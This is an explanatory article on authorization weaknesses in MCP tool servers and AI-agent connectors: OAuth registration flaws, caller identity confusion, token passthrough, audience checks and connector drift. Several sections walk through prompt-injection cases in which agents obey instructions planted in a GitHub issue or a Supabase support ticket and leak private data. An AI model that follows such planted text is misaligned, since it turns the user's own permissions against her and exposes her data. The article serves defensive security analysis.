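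The proxy must not set the cookie that holds the state value until the employee has approved the client on the proxy's page. The proxy later compares this value with the one in the provider's response. If it sets the cookie earlier, an attacker can bypass the page with a crafted request and still pass the comparison. The state value must also work only once and expire soon, for example after ten minutes.

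Zhou and colleagues do not count this attack separately. In their test, all 81 servers that connected users to outside services also offered open registration, so each met at least one of the conditions for the attack. The study doesn't report how many of these servers asked for separate consent, or how many providers remembered a user's earlier consent.

### What the tests of deployed servers found

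Zhou and colleagues used FOFA and Shodan, search engines for internet-connected machines, to look for remote MCP servers. They sent the protocol's opening message to each of the 28,715 candidates they found, and 7,973 answered correctly. Two researchers checked a random sample of 100 of these and found one that was not an MCP server.

Of the 7,973 servers, 3,233 required no authentication, 2,312 used a static token or API key and 2,428 used OAuth. One unauthenticated server in the team's sample belonged to a company's customer-records system, and its operator had intended it for internal use. Anyone who connected could query more than 5,000 records containing names, email addresses, phone numbers and postal addresses.

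The team tested only a small part of the OAuth group for flaws. Registering by hand with each server would have taken too long, so they kept the 1,118 servers that advertised open registration. They then removed 387 duplicates, 32 servers that turned out to need no authentication and seven that sent a response without any action by the user. They could not test another 573: 316 had strict corporate access controls, 207 failed to connect or run, and 50 advertised a registration service that didn't exist. That left 119 servers, about 5% of those with OAuth and 1.5% of all the live servers.

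The researchers connected to these servers from a coding assistant, recorded the traffic and sent altered requests. They then confirmed each suspected flaw by hand.

| Flaw | What the server failed to check or do | Servers (of 119) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Open registration | Restrict the redirect addresses of new clients | 114 |
| Missing or weakened PKCE | Require a hashed challenge | 81 |
| Hidden destination | Show the redirect address on the consent page | 72 |
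| Loose redirect matching | Compare the address exactly with the registered one | 28 |
| Unknown client | Check that someone has registered the client identifier | 12 |
| PKCE in one flow only | Use PKCE towards the outside service as well | 12 |
| Address in the state value | Detect an altered address | 7 |
| Reusable code | Reject a code after its first use | 6 |
| Weak state | Ensure an unpredictable state value | 3 |

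All 119 servers had at least one flaw, but the sample doesn't represent MCP servers in general. The team selected servers that allow open registration, and the most common flaw is a form of open registration, so servers that register clients by hand can't have it. The team also excluded the 316 servers with strict access controls, which may well have been better protected than the rest, and the search engines miss many servers on private networks.

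It is also debatable whether all 114 cases are mistakes. MCP's maintainers had recommended dynamic registration since March 2025 so that applications could connect to servers they had not encountered before. Zhou and colleagues want authorization servers to accept only redirect addresses that fit an approved pattern. That would stop the attacker but also block legitimate web applications that the operator doesn't know about. The weak PKCE on 81 servers is harder to justify, because those servers could require a hashed challenge without excluding any client that follows the specification.

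The total is slightly uncertain because Zhou and colleagues report 325 flaws, but their counts for the nine types add up to 335, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. Their tool raised 379 alerts, and they rejected 54 after checking by hand. They did not take over any real user's account, so the total covers confirmed weaknesses, not completed thefts.

Such flaws are also common outside MCP. Zhou and colleagues cite an earlier test of 100 OAuth providers, 97 of which left at least one known threat unaddressed.

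### Attacks between connected apps

Workflow tools, voice assistants and smart-home services also connect to many outside accounts. *Universal Cross-app Attacks* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies how these integration platforms use OAuth. Usually, a well-known company runs the authorization server and unfamiliar applications ask it for access. On an integration platform, the well-known company runs the client instead, and outside developers supply the apps, each with its own authorization server. An AI application that connects to many tool servers is in much the same position as the platform.

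An attacker can exploit this by publishing an app, perhaps one for weather forecasts. A user who has already connected Dropbox to the platform decides to add the weather app. The platform generates a state value for the weather connection and sends her browser to the attacker's authorization server, which immediately redirects the browser to Dropbox's authorization server. The new request contains the platform's usual details for Dropbox but keeps the state value from the weather connection.

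To Dropbox, this looks like an ordinary request from the platform. If she has approved the platform before, Dropbox may issue a code without asking her again. The code returns to the platform with the state value, which is valid for her browser but belongs to the weather app. The platform therefore sends the code to the attacker's server. The attacker starts connecting Dropbox to his own platform account and inserts the stolen code at the last step, so the platform links her files to his account.

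The redirect address and the state value were genuine, but the platform did not check that the code was issued by the app it had originally contacted. Some platforms identify the app by the redirect address instead. These are vulnerable to the reverse attack, which links the victim's platform account to the attacker's app account. The victim's assistant then saves the victim's data where the attacker can read it.

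Luo and colleagues tested 18 popular platforms and found 11 vulnerable to account takeover and another five to the reverse attack. On nine of the 16 vulnerable platforms, one click on a link could be enough, because the platform would start connecting an app without the user's confirmation. Microsoft Power Automate, Amazon Alexa and Google Home were among those affected, and the researchers worked with the vendors on fixes. The proportion of vulnerable platforms may differ among smaller ones, but the results rule out inexperience with MCP as the main explanation.

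The proposed remedy is to give every app a unique identifier and put it in both the state value and the redirect address. When the code arrives, the platform compares the two identifiers and stops if they differ. The change was slow for platforms that had used a single redirect address for all apps, because each app's developer first had to approve a new address on the app's own authorization server.

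In the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the July 2026 check on the authorization server's name counters the same confusion. According to the protocol, PKCE is no substitute because a client that has confused two servers sends the verifier to the attacker along with the code.

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *Demystifying the (In)Security of OAuth-based Account Linking in Connector Ecosystems* that few authorization servers send the name that this check needs. They examined connectors in productivity apps, automation platforms and AI agent services, and found 40 vendors vulnerable to another attack, session fixation. The attacker begins connecting a mailbox to his own account in an agent application, then sends the resulting link to the employee. She completes the login, and the application links her mailbox to his account without checking that the same person started and finished the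 connection. The PKCE check passes because there is only one flow. The state check may also pass if the application ties the state value to the browser that opened the link.

At eight companies that manage OAuth connections for other developers, one customer could also set up a connector that received codes meant for another customer's connector. Amazon's Bedrock AgentCore had both faults, and Amazon fixed the second by giving each connector its own redirect address. To prevent session fixation, Luo and colleagues recommend that the application complete the flow in the user's logged-in session, so that it can compare identities.

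The Internet Engineering Task Force, which maintains the OAuth standards, is working on general advice. Its draft *Updates to OAuth 2.0 Security Best Current Practice* (Würtele, Hosseyni and colleagues, 2026), which Luo co-authored, extends the existing guidance to newly discovered threats.

### A login address supplied by the server

An attacker may not need a code if the client acts on whatever a tool server sends it. When an AI application first connects to a remote MCP server, the server sends the address where the user should log in, and the client opens it in the browser. JFrog's *Critical RCE Vulnerability in mcp-remote* (2025) describes how mcp-remote, a program that lets AI applications built for local tool servers reach remote ones, opened this address without checking it first.

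On Windows, mcp-remote passed the address to the system's command shell, which could interpret parts of it as commands. A malicious server could therefore run commands on the user's computer as soon as the application connected. On macOS and Linux, JFrog could start programs but had less control over them. The flaw, CVE-2025-6514, received a severity score of 9.6 out of 10. MITRE's *CVE-2025-6514* (2025) lists versions 0.0.5 to 0.1.15 as affected, and version 0.1.16 contains the fix. JFrog demonstrated the attack and reports no use of it by criminals.

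OAuth's protections don't help here, because the attack succeeds before the user logs in or approves anything. Commands that run under her account can generally read the keys and tokens she can. Even when the server's operator is honest, someone on the same local network can replace the address on its way to the client if the connection is unencrypted.

Under the Model Context Protocol's current guidance, clients must reject any login address that isn't an ordinary web address, and must not open login addresses through a shell. They should be equally careful with the other addresses a server supplies during set-up, because a client that runs in a company's cloud and fetches them without checking can end up querying internal systems, including cloud metadata services.

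### Client ID metadata documents and the July 2026 rules

MCP's preferred replacement for open registration is the client ID metadata document, a short file that an application's developer publishes on their own website. The Model Context Protocol's *Client Registration* (2026) requires the file to contain at least its own web address as the client identifier, and the application's name and redirect addresses. The authorization server checks that the identifier exactly matches the address the file came from, and accepts only the redirect addresses listed in the file.

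Metadata documents make impersonation harder. Under open registration, anyone can call an application "Mail Assistant" and attach any redirect address. With metadata documents, an attacker who uses the real assistant's identifier can't add his own redirect address, because he doesn't control the assistant's file. He can still publish a file on his own domain, with a similar name and his own redirect address, and ask the employee to approve it. Authorization servers may refuse unknown domains, but a server that is open to all clients will accept his, and the employee then has to notice the wrong address.

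Metadata documents also can't prove which program is listening on localhost. A malicious program on the employee's computer can present the real assistant's identifier, and the consent page will show the real assistant's name. The Model Context Protocol requires the page to display the host name of the redirect address, but that is "localhost" for both programs. The specification therefore recommends an extra warning and allows servers to require further proof of the application's identity.

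The July 2026 specification covers most of the missing checks, with different degrees of force.

| Check | Responsible party | July 2026 rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Match redirect addresses exactly | Authorization server | Must |
| Use PKCE, and stop if the server doesn't announce support | Client | Must |
| Use and verify the state value | Client | Should |
| Show the redirect host name to the user | Authorization server | Must |
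| Warn about clients with only localhost addresses | Authorization server | Should |
| Obtain consent for each dynamically registered client | Proxy with a fixed client identifier | Must |
| Support metadata documents | Client and authorization server | Should |
| Limit which client domains to accept | Authorization server | May |

The PKCE rule for clients does not catch a server that announces support but still accepts requests without the challenge. An honest client always sends the challenge, so it would not detect the problem. Zhou and colleagues therefore want the authorization server to reject such requests. MCP already requires authorization servers to implement OAuth 2.1, which makes PKCE compulsory in nearly all cases, so the 81 servers did not meet an existing requirement.

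The rule on consent at proxies refers to dynamically registered clients, but a proxy that switches to metadata documents needs the same protection. An attacker could publish a metadata document as easily as register a client, and the mail provider would still remember the employee's approval of the proxy.

Open registration is deprecated but will also remain in use for some time. The Model Context Protocol's new policy requires maintainers to wait at least twelve months before removing a deprecated feature, so the option will stay in the specification until at least July 2027. Zhou and colleagues published their results in May 2026, before the revision, so their figures can't show whether operators have begun to change.

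## Tool servers that act for the wrong caller

Even if the employee connects her mailbox without interference, someone else may be able to use the connection afterwards. The mail tool server holds a token for her mailbox. If it uses that token for every search request it receives, anyone who can reach the server can read her mail without stealing a credential.

Huang and colleagues call it caller identity confusion when a server assumes that whoever reaches it is the party who authorised it. Ordinary web applications mostly avoid this problem by logging each user in and attaching the user's identity to every request. Tool calls, however, come from a language model, which is often run by another company and may keep no record of the user between requests, so the tool server can't rely on the model to identify the user. Many developers therefore have the user log in once and let the server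 keep the resulting authorisation.

### Three ways of treating callers

Suppose that all of a company's employees use the same mail tool server. Its developer could have written it in one of three ways.

The server might make no check at all. It then runs every tool call that arrives, with whatever credentials it holds.

A tool server might ask for a login once and then use the same token for everyone. The first employee to connect signs in to her mailbox, and the server saves her token. When a colleague connects an hour later and asks for his latest messages, the server uses her token and returns her messages. A developer testing alone can easily miss this fault, because he sees a login page and then his own mail.

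The server might instead tie each authorization to a caller. It identifies the caller and uses only a token that this person authorized, so the colleague has to log in to his own mailbox before he can search anything. "Caller" can mean an application or the person using it, and a server with several users needs to identify the person. If it identifies only the application, it still can't distinguish between two employees who use the same assistant.

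Huang and colleagues found the shared login in a server for Slack and in another for Amazon's cloud-cost data. Each server authenticates at start-up with a powerful credential and uses it for all later calls. Anyone able to call the Slack server could read and post messages, and their activity would appear in Slack only under the legitimate account.

The MCP specification allows a server to reuse an authorization without defining whose requests it covers, but the team does not blame the specification. Otsuka and colleagues also describe identity as outside MCP's scope by design. Under MCP's authorization rules, a remote server can identify whose request it is handling because the client must send an access token with every HTTP request and the server must validate it. Confusion arises when the developer leaves authorization out, which MCP permits, or when the server validates one person's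 token and then uses another person's credential.

### Tracing a tool call to a sensitive operation

Huang and colleagues built an analyser, MCPAuthChecker, that looks for this fault by following each tool call through the program. Checking only for login code isn't enough, because a server that shares one login among all callers also contains login code.

1. It finds the places where tool calls enter the program. Developers register tools in many ways, and the analyser recognises seven of them, including lists that the program assembles while running.
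2. From each entry point, it follows the function calls and the data passed between them until it reaches a sensitive operation, such as running a command, reading a file or contacting another service.
3. It looks for authorization checks along that path. It records the kind of credential, whether the check happens once at start-up or on every call, and whether the result applies only to the current caller.
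4. If the path contains authorization code but its effect is unclear, the analyser runs the server and calls the tool. A call that succeeds without a login prompt or a refusal counts as possible under the existing authorization.

In the shared mail server, the path runs from the search tool to a function that loads the saved token, and then to the mail service. Even if the function checks that a token exists, the analyser would flag the path because no step compares the token's owner with the caller.

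The team ran the analyser on 6,137 open-source projects, 2,421 in Python and 3,716 in JavaScript or TypeScript. It counted a server as secure only if the server correctly enforced authorization on each call, and found 2,846 (46.4%) insecure.

| Class | What the server does | Servers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Secure | Enforces authorization on each call | 2,554 |
| No authorization | Makes no check before or during a call | 1,279 |
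| Cached authorization | Checks once and reuses the result | 242 |
| Runtime authorization | Checks during calls, but relies on stored state or partial checks | 1,639 |

The three insecure classes add up to 3,160, so some servers must belong to more than one. The secure and insecure servers together make 5,400, and the paper doesn't account for the other 737. If the analyser could not classify them, 52.7% of the servers it did classify are insecure.

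According to the paper's abstract, most servers rely on persistent authorization, but the table doesn't support this. The cached class has only 242 servers. Even counting the whole runtime class, the total is at most 1,881, about 31% of the sample. The runtime class is also the loosest of the three, since it covers checks that a server "may" apply inconsistently.

Popular projects were no more secure than obscure ones. Among projects with at most 50 GitHub stars, 52% of the classified servers were insecure. The share was 65% among projects with more than 1,000 stars, though that group had only 66 classified servers.

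### How accurate the analyser was

Huang and colleagues checked the analyser by hand on 100 randomly chosen projects, half of them in Python.

| Task | Found, Python | Found, JavaScript/TypeScript | False positives |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Identify the tools | 94.1% | 100% | 7.4% and 8.0% |
| Detect authorization | 92.3% | 90.1% | 4.2% and 4.8% |
| Detect what a tool can do | 94.0% | 96.0% | 9.0% and 8.0% |

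If the second row gives the share of real authorization checks that the analyser found, the analyser missed 8% to 10% of them, and each miss could make a protected tool look unprotected. The live test in step 4 would not correct such a mistake, because the team ran it only on tools where the analyser had already found authorization code. The paper also gives no error rate for the final verdict on a server, which depends on all three tasks.

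The confirmed cases come from a separate examination of 87 popular MCP-related projects, each with more than 1,000 stars. Eight of them, about 9%, had authentication faults that could let an attacker run commands on the server. The developers of two had already received similar reports, with CVE entries, and the developers of a third had fixed the fault in their latest release. The other five were still in private disclosure when the team wrote the paper. The 9% figure is far below 46.4%, but it covers only the most serious outcome. The team worked on source code and on copies it ran itself, so the study contains no evidence of attacks on real users.

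### A local server with one user

Many of the flagged servers may be safe where people run them. For example, the employee might install a mail tool server on her own laptop, where her AI application reaches it over standard input and output, which strangers on the network can't use. The server takes her token from its environment, as recommended in MCP's rules, and uses it for every call. The analyser would probably class this server as insecure because its code doesn't check the caller, even though its only caller is her own assistant.

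The attack that Huang and colleagues describe requires someone who can send tool calls to the server remotely, and they did not establish that this was possible for each project. Their live tests used the connecting program mcp-remote to give local and remote servers the same interface, so a local server could fail even if no outsider could reach it in normal use. The paper doesn't report how many of the 2,846 servers run only locally, so the figure counts servers that would be unsafe if several parties could call them.

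Zhou and colleagues found that many of the live servers they reached over the internet required no authentication, so exposure does occur. Neither study shows how many of the programs that Huang and colleagues flagged are among these unauthenticated servers.

A local server can lose its protection even if its tools don't change. If its owner switches it to HTTP, perhaps so that two applications can share it, other programs on the machine can call it. So can a malicious web page that uses DNS rebinding, in which the attacker's domain name starts to point to the visitor's own computer. A team may also move the server to a shared machine, where everyone uses the token of whoever set it up. The Model Context Protocol's security guidance recommends standard input and output for local servers. For those that use HTTP, it recommends requiring a token or using a channel with restricted access.

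### Shared service accounts

A server that identifies every caller correctly may still give one of them too much data. This risk is lower for the mail tool server because it holds a separate token for each mailbox. As long as it uses the employee's own token, the mail service will return only her messages.

The ticket tool server has to apply each employee's access limits itself, because its company-wide API key belongs to a shared service account that represents the whole company in the ticket system. That key can read every project, including the one where the personnel department records complaints about staff.

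Suppose she asks the assistant for all tickets that mention a customer called Morgan, and a colleague also called Morgan is the subject of a personnel complaint. A correct server would handle the search as follows.

1. It validates the access token that came with the request and reads the employee's identity from it.
2. It looks up which projects she may read. The personnel project isn't among them.
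3. It adds this list of projects to the search and sends the search to the ticket system with the company key.
4. It returns the results, which contain only tickets from her projects.

If the developer forgets step 3, the ticket system searches everything and returns the complaint. No one has stolen or forged anything, and the ticket system's log contains an ordinary search by the tool server.

The developer must repeat this check for every tool. A server that filters searches but lets anyone open a ticket by its number still exposes the complaint. The server must also take the employee's identity from the token, because if the search tool has a "user" field, the language model fills it in, and a message it has read could influence the name it chooses. A server that caches search results must store them separately for each user, or a personnel manager's results may go to the next person who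 searches for Morgan. If the server keeps its own copy of the permission list, that copy will be out of date for a while after someone changes jobs.

A server also needs to check who is calling when work spans several requests. Huang and colleagues recommend creating a session when a client connects and tying it to the token, the client and the connection. Their sample code compares the client's stated name with a stored one, which is weak unless something else proves the name. MCP's current revision has also removed protocol-level sessions. A server that keeps data between calls, such as a half-written ticket, now issues an identifier that the client sends back with later calls. Under MCP, the server must not treat that identifier as proof of who is calling. It should store the draft under both the identifier and the user from the verified token, so that another employee who guesses the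 identifier can't retrieve the draft.

A company can avoid much of this work if the ticket system supports OAuth. The tool server can then obtain a token for each employee, and the ticket system applies its existing limits. The tool server still has to choose the right token for each request.

### Asana's data exposure

Asana, which makes work-management software, released an MCP server on 1 May 2025. On 4 June it discovered a fault that could have shown one customer's data to another. In a notice quoted by the security company UpGuard (2025), Asana told customers that the fault might have exposed information "to other Asana MCP users". The exposure was limited to projects, tasks and other items within an MCP user's permissions, which probably means that other users could have seen data that user had access to.

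Asana took the server offline and notified affected customers on 16 June. In status updates reproduced in IsDown's *Outage in Asana* (2025), Asana attributed the problem to "a bug affecting our Model Context Protocol (MCP) server". The server came back online on 17 June. Asana reset every connection, so customers had to reconnect manually, and asked them to delete any data that belonged to someone else. It said the exposure did not result from a hack, and there was no sign that anyone had exploited it.

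The Asana case confirms that a tool server can breach the separation between customers without an attacker or a stolen credential. It is unclear which check was missing, because Lyons, reporting for *The Register*, found no details of the coding error in Asana's incident report, and the company did not answer questions about the fault or the number of customers affected. The cause could have been a shared service account, a cached authorization, or search results that the server stored without the user's name.

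### Token passthrough

Some developers skip the tool server's separate token for the mail service and use token passthrough instead. The application obtains a token that the mail service accepts, then sends it to the tool server, which forwards it unchanged. The server then needs no second login and doesn't have to store mailbox tokens.

The shortcut changes which service checks what.

| Question | Separate tokens | Token passthrough |
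| --- | --- | --- |
| Is this token meant for the tool server? | The tool server checks the first token | Nobody checks |
| Is this token meant for the mail service? | The mail service checks the second token | The mail service checks the forwarded token |
| Which application is calling? | The tool server reads it from the first token | The tool server may be unable to tell |
| Who appears in the mail service's log? | The tool server, acting for the employee | Whoever the forwarded token names |

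The tool server forwards the token without checking the caller and leaves the decision to the mail service. The mail service may accept the token because it is valid and has the right audience, on the assumption that the tool server has checked the caller. Suppose a thief has copied a mailbox token that the employee once gave to a calendar application. He can send it to the tool server, which will forward it and return her messages. He could try the token at the mail service directly, but the tool server gives him a trusted route and hides where the request came from.

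An investigator would then have trouble reconstructing the theft. The mail service may log the request under the calendar application's name, although the tool server sent it. The tool server may not record the caller's identity, because it often can't read a token that another company issued.

Passthrough also lets callers bypass the tool server's limits. The company might configure the server to return at most 100 messages an hour and to exclude a confidential folder. But the application holds a token that the mail service also accepts, so anyone who controls the application or steals the token can go directly to the mail service and avoid both limits. The tool server's operator receives the same token and could use it for anything its scope allows.

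The Model Context Protocol therefore forbids servers from accepting or forwarding any token that is not valid for their own resources. To call another service, a tool server must use a separate token from that service's authorization server. It can get one through a login like the one for the employee's mailbox or, where the authorization server supports it, by exchanging the token it received. The rule applies even to a server that only relays requests. According to the protocol, such a server may later need its own controls, which are easier to add if the tokens are already separate.

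### A token for one server only

The ban depends on the tool server being able to identify which tokens are meant for it. To make this possible, MCP clients must name the server when they request a token. They do this in the resource parameter, which comes from *Resource Indicators for OAuth 2.0* (RFC 8707), a 2020 standard from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF).

The AI application sends the mail tool server's address in this parameter both when it opens the login page and when it exchanges the authorization code. The authorization server then writes the address into the token as the audience. The employee's decoded token might contain these fields, with the addresses shortened.

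| Field | Value | Meaning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| iss | login.example | The authorization server that issued the token |
| sub | employee-4821 | The user |
| client_id | assistant.example | The application that requested the token |
| aud | mail-tools.example | The only server that should accept it |
| scope | mail:read | Permission to read mail |
| exp | 1791367200 | Expires at 10:00 UTC on 7 October 2026 |

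The authorization server signs the token, so nobody can change the audience without invalidating the signature.

When a request arrives, the tool server verifies the signature and the expiry time, then compares the audience with its own address. If any of these checks fails, it rejects the request with status code 401 (no valid authorization). Otherwise, it compares the scope with the requested action and returns status code 403 (insufficient permission) if the scope is too narrow. The mail tool server should respond as follows at 09:30 on that day.

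| Request to the mail tool server | Decision |
| --- | --- |
| Search mail with the token above | Accept |
| Search mail with a token whose audience is notes-tools.example | Reject (401) |
| Search mail with a token that expired at 09:00 | Reject (401) |
| Send mail with the token above | Reject (403) |
| Search mail with a thief's copy of the token above | Accept |

The second row shows how the audience check stops a dishonest operator of the notes server from searching mail with his users' tokens. The check also prevents passthrough, because a token that the mail service accepts has the mail service as its audience, so a tool server that checks audiences will reject the token instead of forwarding it.

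RFC 8707 says only that authorization servers "should" restrict a token to the named resource, so some may ignore the resource parameter, and the client may not find out. McGuinness and Hanson (2026), in *OAuth 2.0 Resource Parameter in Access Token Response*, propose that the authorization server return the resource alongside the token, so that the client can confirm where the token is valid. Their proposal is still a draft. A tool server must reject a token unless it can verify that the token was meant for it. If its authorization server ignores the parameter, the tool server's operator needs another way to verify tokens and may be tempted to turn the check off.

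Asana now separates tokens by the type of application. Developers register an "MCP app" to use its current MCP server, and tokens for that app do not work with Asana's standard programming interface, so someone who steals one can't use it there. Asana treats the resource parameter as optional, although MCP requires clients to send it.

### What an audience check cannot detect

The thief in the last row of the table succeeds because the audience specifies which server the token is for but not who may send it. To reject him, the server would need proof that the sender holds a key that only the AI application has. A token also passes the audience check if an attacker obtained it by deceiving the employee or a proxy during login, because the authorization server issued it for the correct server.

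A token's audience does not limit what a caller can do once the server has accepted the token. Asana's MCP tokens last an hour and can't exceed the user's own permissions, but Asana does not restrict them by scope, so each one gives access to every tool on the server, including tools added later. A thief can use a stolen token only on the MCP server, but can do anything the user could do through that server.

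An audience check at the ticket tool server would not have protected the personnel complaint either, because the employee's token was valid and had reached the right server. The fault was in the server's next request, which it made with the company's key. API keys of that kind usually have no audience field to check.

The check can't detect prompt injection either, because the resulting request carries the employee's genuine token from her own application to the right server.

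## Valid permissions used for an attacker's purpose

An attacker can misuse the employee's mailbox token without copying it if he can influence the assistant that uses it, and every check on the token will still pass. He can put instructions where the assistant will read them, or take over the employee's account with the AI application and type them himself.

### A public issue that opened private repositories

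GitHub's MCP server lets an agent read and change code repositories on a user's behalf. Many developers keep public and private repositories under one account, and anyone can normally post an issue (a bug report or change request) on a public repository. Invariant Labs, a security company, showed in *GitHub MCP Exploited* (May 2025) how such an issue could expose the private repositories.

1. The attacker posts an issue on the user's public repository. Its text asks for information about the owner's other projects.
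2. The user asks the assistant to look through the open issues and deal with them.
3. The agent reads the attacker's issue, treats the text as part of its task, and opens the private repositories with the user's token.
4. It writes what it found into a pull request, a proposed change to the code, on the public repository, where anyone can read it.

Invariant Labs ran this attack against its own test account with Claude 4 Opus, then one of the most capable models available, and the private details became public. GitHub's server did what the token allowed at every step, and Invariant Labs did not blame the server's code. The user had permission to read the private repositories and write to the public one. She had never decided that material could move from one to the other, and the token could not encode that limit.

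Willison's *The Summer of Johann* describes a pattern that the security researcher Johann Rehberger calls the AI kill chain, in which prompt injection turns the agent into a confused deputy that then calls a tool automatically. Many assistants try to break the chain by asking the user to confirm each call. Invariant Labs pointed out that users often choose "always allow" and stop watching, which removes the safeguard.

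A token limited to the public repository would have stopped the attack at step 3. GitHub's fine-grained tokens let an owner select the repositories a token covers, so the request for private files would have failed regardless of what the agent had read. The user would then need another token, and preferably another session, for private work. Invariant Labs suggested a rule with a similar effect that limits the agent to one repository per session, even if its token covers more.

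GitHub has since added an optional lockdown mode to the server. In public repositories, it filters out text written by anyone who lacks permission to change the code, so the stranger's issue would not reach the model. It also filters out strangers' genuine bug reports, which are often the reason people point an agent at the issues. The server can also run in read-only mode, which would have prevented the pull request in step 4 but not the reading in step 3.

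### A database key above the row-level rules

Supabase hosts databases for other companies' applications. These companies can use row-level security, a set of database rules that control which rows each user may see. For example, the rules can let a customer read only her own support tickets. Supabase also issues a privileged key, the service role key, which bypasses the rules so that administrators' software can work with all the data.

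General Analysis, another security company, built a small support system to test what happens when an agent uses that level of access, and described the result in *Supabase MCP Can Leak Your Entire SQL Database* (2025). The attacker writes a support message that contains instructions for an AI assistant. The message does no harm in the support staff's own software, which can't open the table of secret tokens in the same database. Later, a developer asks a coding assistant to show the latest tickets. The assistant connects through Supabase's MCP server with the privileged role, reads the message, follows its instructions, and copies the secret tokens into the support conversation. The attacker then reloads the page and sees the tokens in a reply to the ticket.

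Even if the row-level rules were correct for every human user, they would have made no difference, because the agent's role was exempt from them. The developer needed an agent that could read tickets, so a database role with access to only the ticket tables would have been enough. With that role, the attempt to read the secret tokens would have failed.

Supabase has since promoted a read-only mode and the option of limiting a connection to one project, and it advises developers not to connect agents to production data. It also wraps query results in a warning not to follow instructions inside them, but the model may ignore it. Read-only mode would have stopped the assistant from writing its reply into the ticket. However, if the role can still read every table, an assistant with a second tool, such as one for sending mail, can leak the data through that tool.

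Both findings are demonstrations, and neither company reported a victim. They show that narrower permissions can still offer protection after an attacker has fooled the model. But the owner has to choose those permissions beforehand, and in both cases broad permissions were more convenient.

### When an attacker takes over the assistant account

An attacker who controls the employee's account with the AI application can ask her assistant to search her mail, and the assistant will treat the request as hers.

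Researchers at the security start-up Hacktron reached OpenAI's internal code this way in July 2026 and published their account in September. Plumb (2026), in *Monorepos make coding agents more useful*, and Mint's *Hackers used Anthropic’s Claude to break into OpenAI* describe the steps. OpenAI's community forum ran on Discourse's software and let people sign in with their OpenAI accounts. The researchers found a bug in Discourse's image processing and, with Claude's help, used it to run their own code on the forum's server, where they could reach users' sign-in tokens.

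These tokens should have worked only on the forum, but ChatGPT also accepted them. Hacktron attributes this to a misconfiguration in OpenAI's login system, which let the researchers take over the accounts of people who had signed in to the forum, without those people doing anything further. One was an OpenAI employee who had linked Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to the company's GitHub organisation. Through Codex, the researchers opened a pull request that added their team's name to a documentation file. They went from the first bug to the internal repository in less than 72 hours.

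An attack of this kind can begin with stolen tokens, but the researchers did not have to steal a GitHub credential. According to BeyondTrust's *How Command Injection Vulnerability in OpenAI Codex Leads to GitHub Token Compromise*, a user authorises the Codex application through GitHub's OAuth flow, and the connector generates short-lived, scoped tokens that work on the user's behalf. The short lifetime protects against someone who copies a token but does little against someone who controls the account, because the connector obtains a fresh token for their next request.

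The two reports differ slightly on how much the researchers saw. Plumb writes that they stopped short of reading OpenAI's source code. According to Mint, they could read files in the repository, and OpenAI's review found "limited reads" of private-repository metadata and code changes. OpenAI did not accept the pull request. The repository is thought to hold valuable algorithms but not the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

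OpenAI narrowed the permissions of the forum's sign-in tokens and revoked the affected tokens and sessions. About 14 hours after the report, it confirmed that it had fixed its part of the problem. Discourse had fixed the image bug the day it learned of it. These repairs close the route from the forum to ChatGPT, but they don't limit what an attacker can do with a linked Codex account after taking it over another way.

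Narrower GitHub permissions would have helped only in part. An administrator can limit an application to chosen repositories and give it either read-only or write access. But OpenAI keeps much of its code in a monorepo, a single repository for many projects, and Plumb notes that GitHub's permissions can't restrict reading to particular directories within a repository. Read-only access would have prevented the pull request but left the code readable. Required reviews control which changes enter the main code, but they don't restrict who can read it. Erik Avakian, a former government security chief whom Plumb interviewed, concludes that code with different security needs may not belong in the same monorepo.

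The researchers noted that users can also connect Slack and email to ChatGPT and Codex, so one account can give access to much more than code. An employee who protects her mailbox with a strong password and a second login step may protect her assistant less carefully. The assistant's connector is already logged in to the mailbox, so anyone who takes over the assistant can skip that login.

A stolen session cookie can have the same effect. Browsers send this cookie to show that a user has already logged in, and infostealers routinely copy it. If Claude or another assistant accepts the copied cookie from the thief's computer, the thief can ask the assistant to search any mail the victim has connected. Changing the mailbox password may not stop the thief, because the connector uses its own token. The victim also has to end the assistant's sessions, and disconnecting the mailbox in the meantime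 limits what the thief can read.

### Permissions that grow after approval

Connectors can change after users approve them, so what an intruder or an injected instruction can do also depends on when the attack happens. PromptArmor's *Claude and ChatGPT Connectors Change Every 9 Minutes* reports that 931 of the 2,517 connectors in the two products' catalogues (37%) changed between mid-May and the end of June 2026. Together they gained 1,686 tools and requested 86 new OAuth scopes. Twenty-one connectors that could previously only read gained tools that create, edit or delete content, including some that send email.

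| Connector | Tools | Tools that can write | Tools marked destructive | Scopes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dropbox | 8 to 24 | 3 to 10 | 0 to 4 | 0 to 8 |
| Slack | 14 to 32 | Not given | Not given | 1 to 34 |
| Miro | 5 to 31 | 1 to 15 | Not given | Not given |
| Google Drive | 35 to 47 | Not given | 9 to 16 | Not given |

The authorization server normally fixes a token's scope when issuing it, so a connector that needs more scope has to obtain another token, usually with the user's consent. But a new tool may not need a new token. If the employee gave a connector permission to read and write files when it offered only a search tool, its developer can later add a delete tool that her existing token will cover. PromptArmor says such changes rarely bring a notification or a new request for consent.

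A connector can also change without gaining new capabilities. PromptArmor counted 1,127 rewritten tool descriptions, which the model uses to decide when to call a tool. It also found 283 connectors that had started adding instructions to the model's context through a new field in ChatGPT. Most use the field to help the model use the connector correctly, but the Aleph connector included an instruction for the agent to submit feedback whenever a tool gave wrong or incomplete results. That feedback could include sensitive material from the user's work.

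PromptArmor says little about its method, and some of its figures need careful reading. The Dropbox connector's rise from zero scopes to eight probably reflects partly a change in what it declared, since it could hardly have had three tools that write files without any permissions. The reported rate of one change every nine minutes would produce about 6,700 changes in six weeks, but the report's categories add up to 3,937. PromptArmor also describes the 2,517 connectors as already live, although its charts show only 1,442 in the two catalogues in early May. Many must have joined during the study and had less time to change, so the share of older connectors that changed may exceed 37%. The company sells monitoring for connectors, and it reports no case of an attacker exploiting one of these changes.

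Between mid-May and the end of June, the share of ChatGPT's connector actions that can write rose from 27.6% to 31.5%. In Claude's catalogue, the share fell from 28.0% to 27.3%, although the number of tools grew.

*Думаете, что знаете, какие права выдали своему ИИ-агенту* (Antipov, 2026) reports another PromptArmor finding, that 189 of 487 Claude connectors could pass requests on to other AI providers. An employer that has approved Anthropic's handling of its data may not have considered these other providers.

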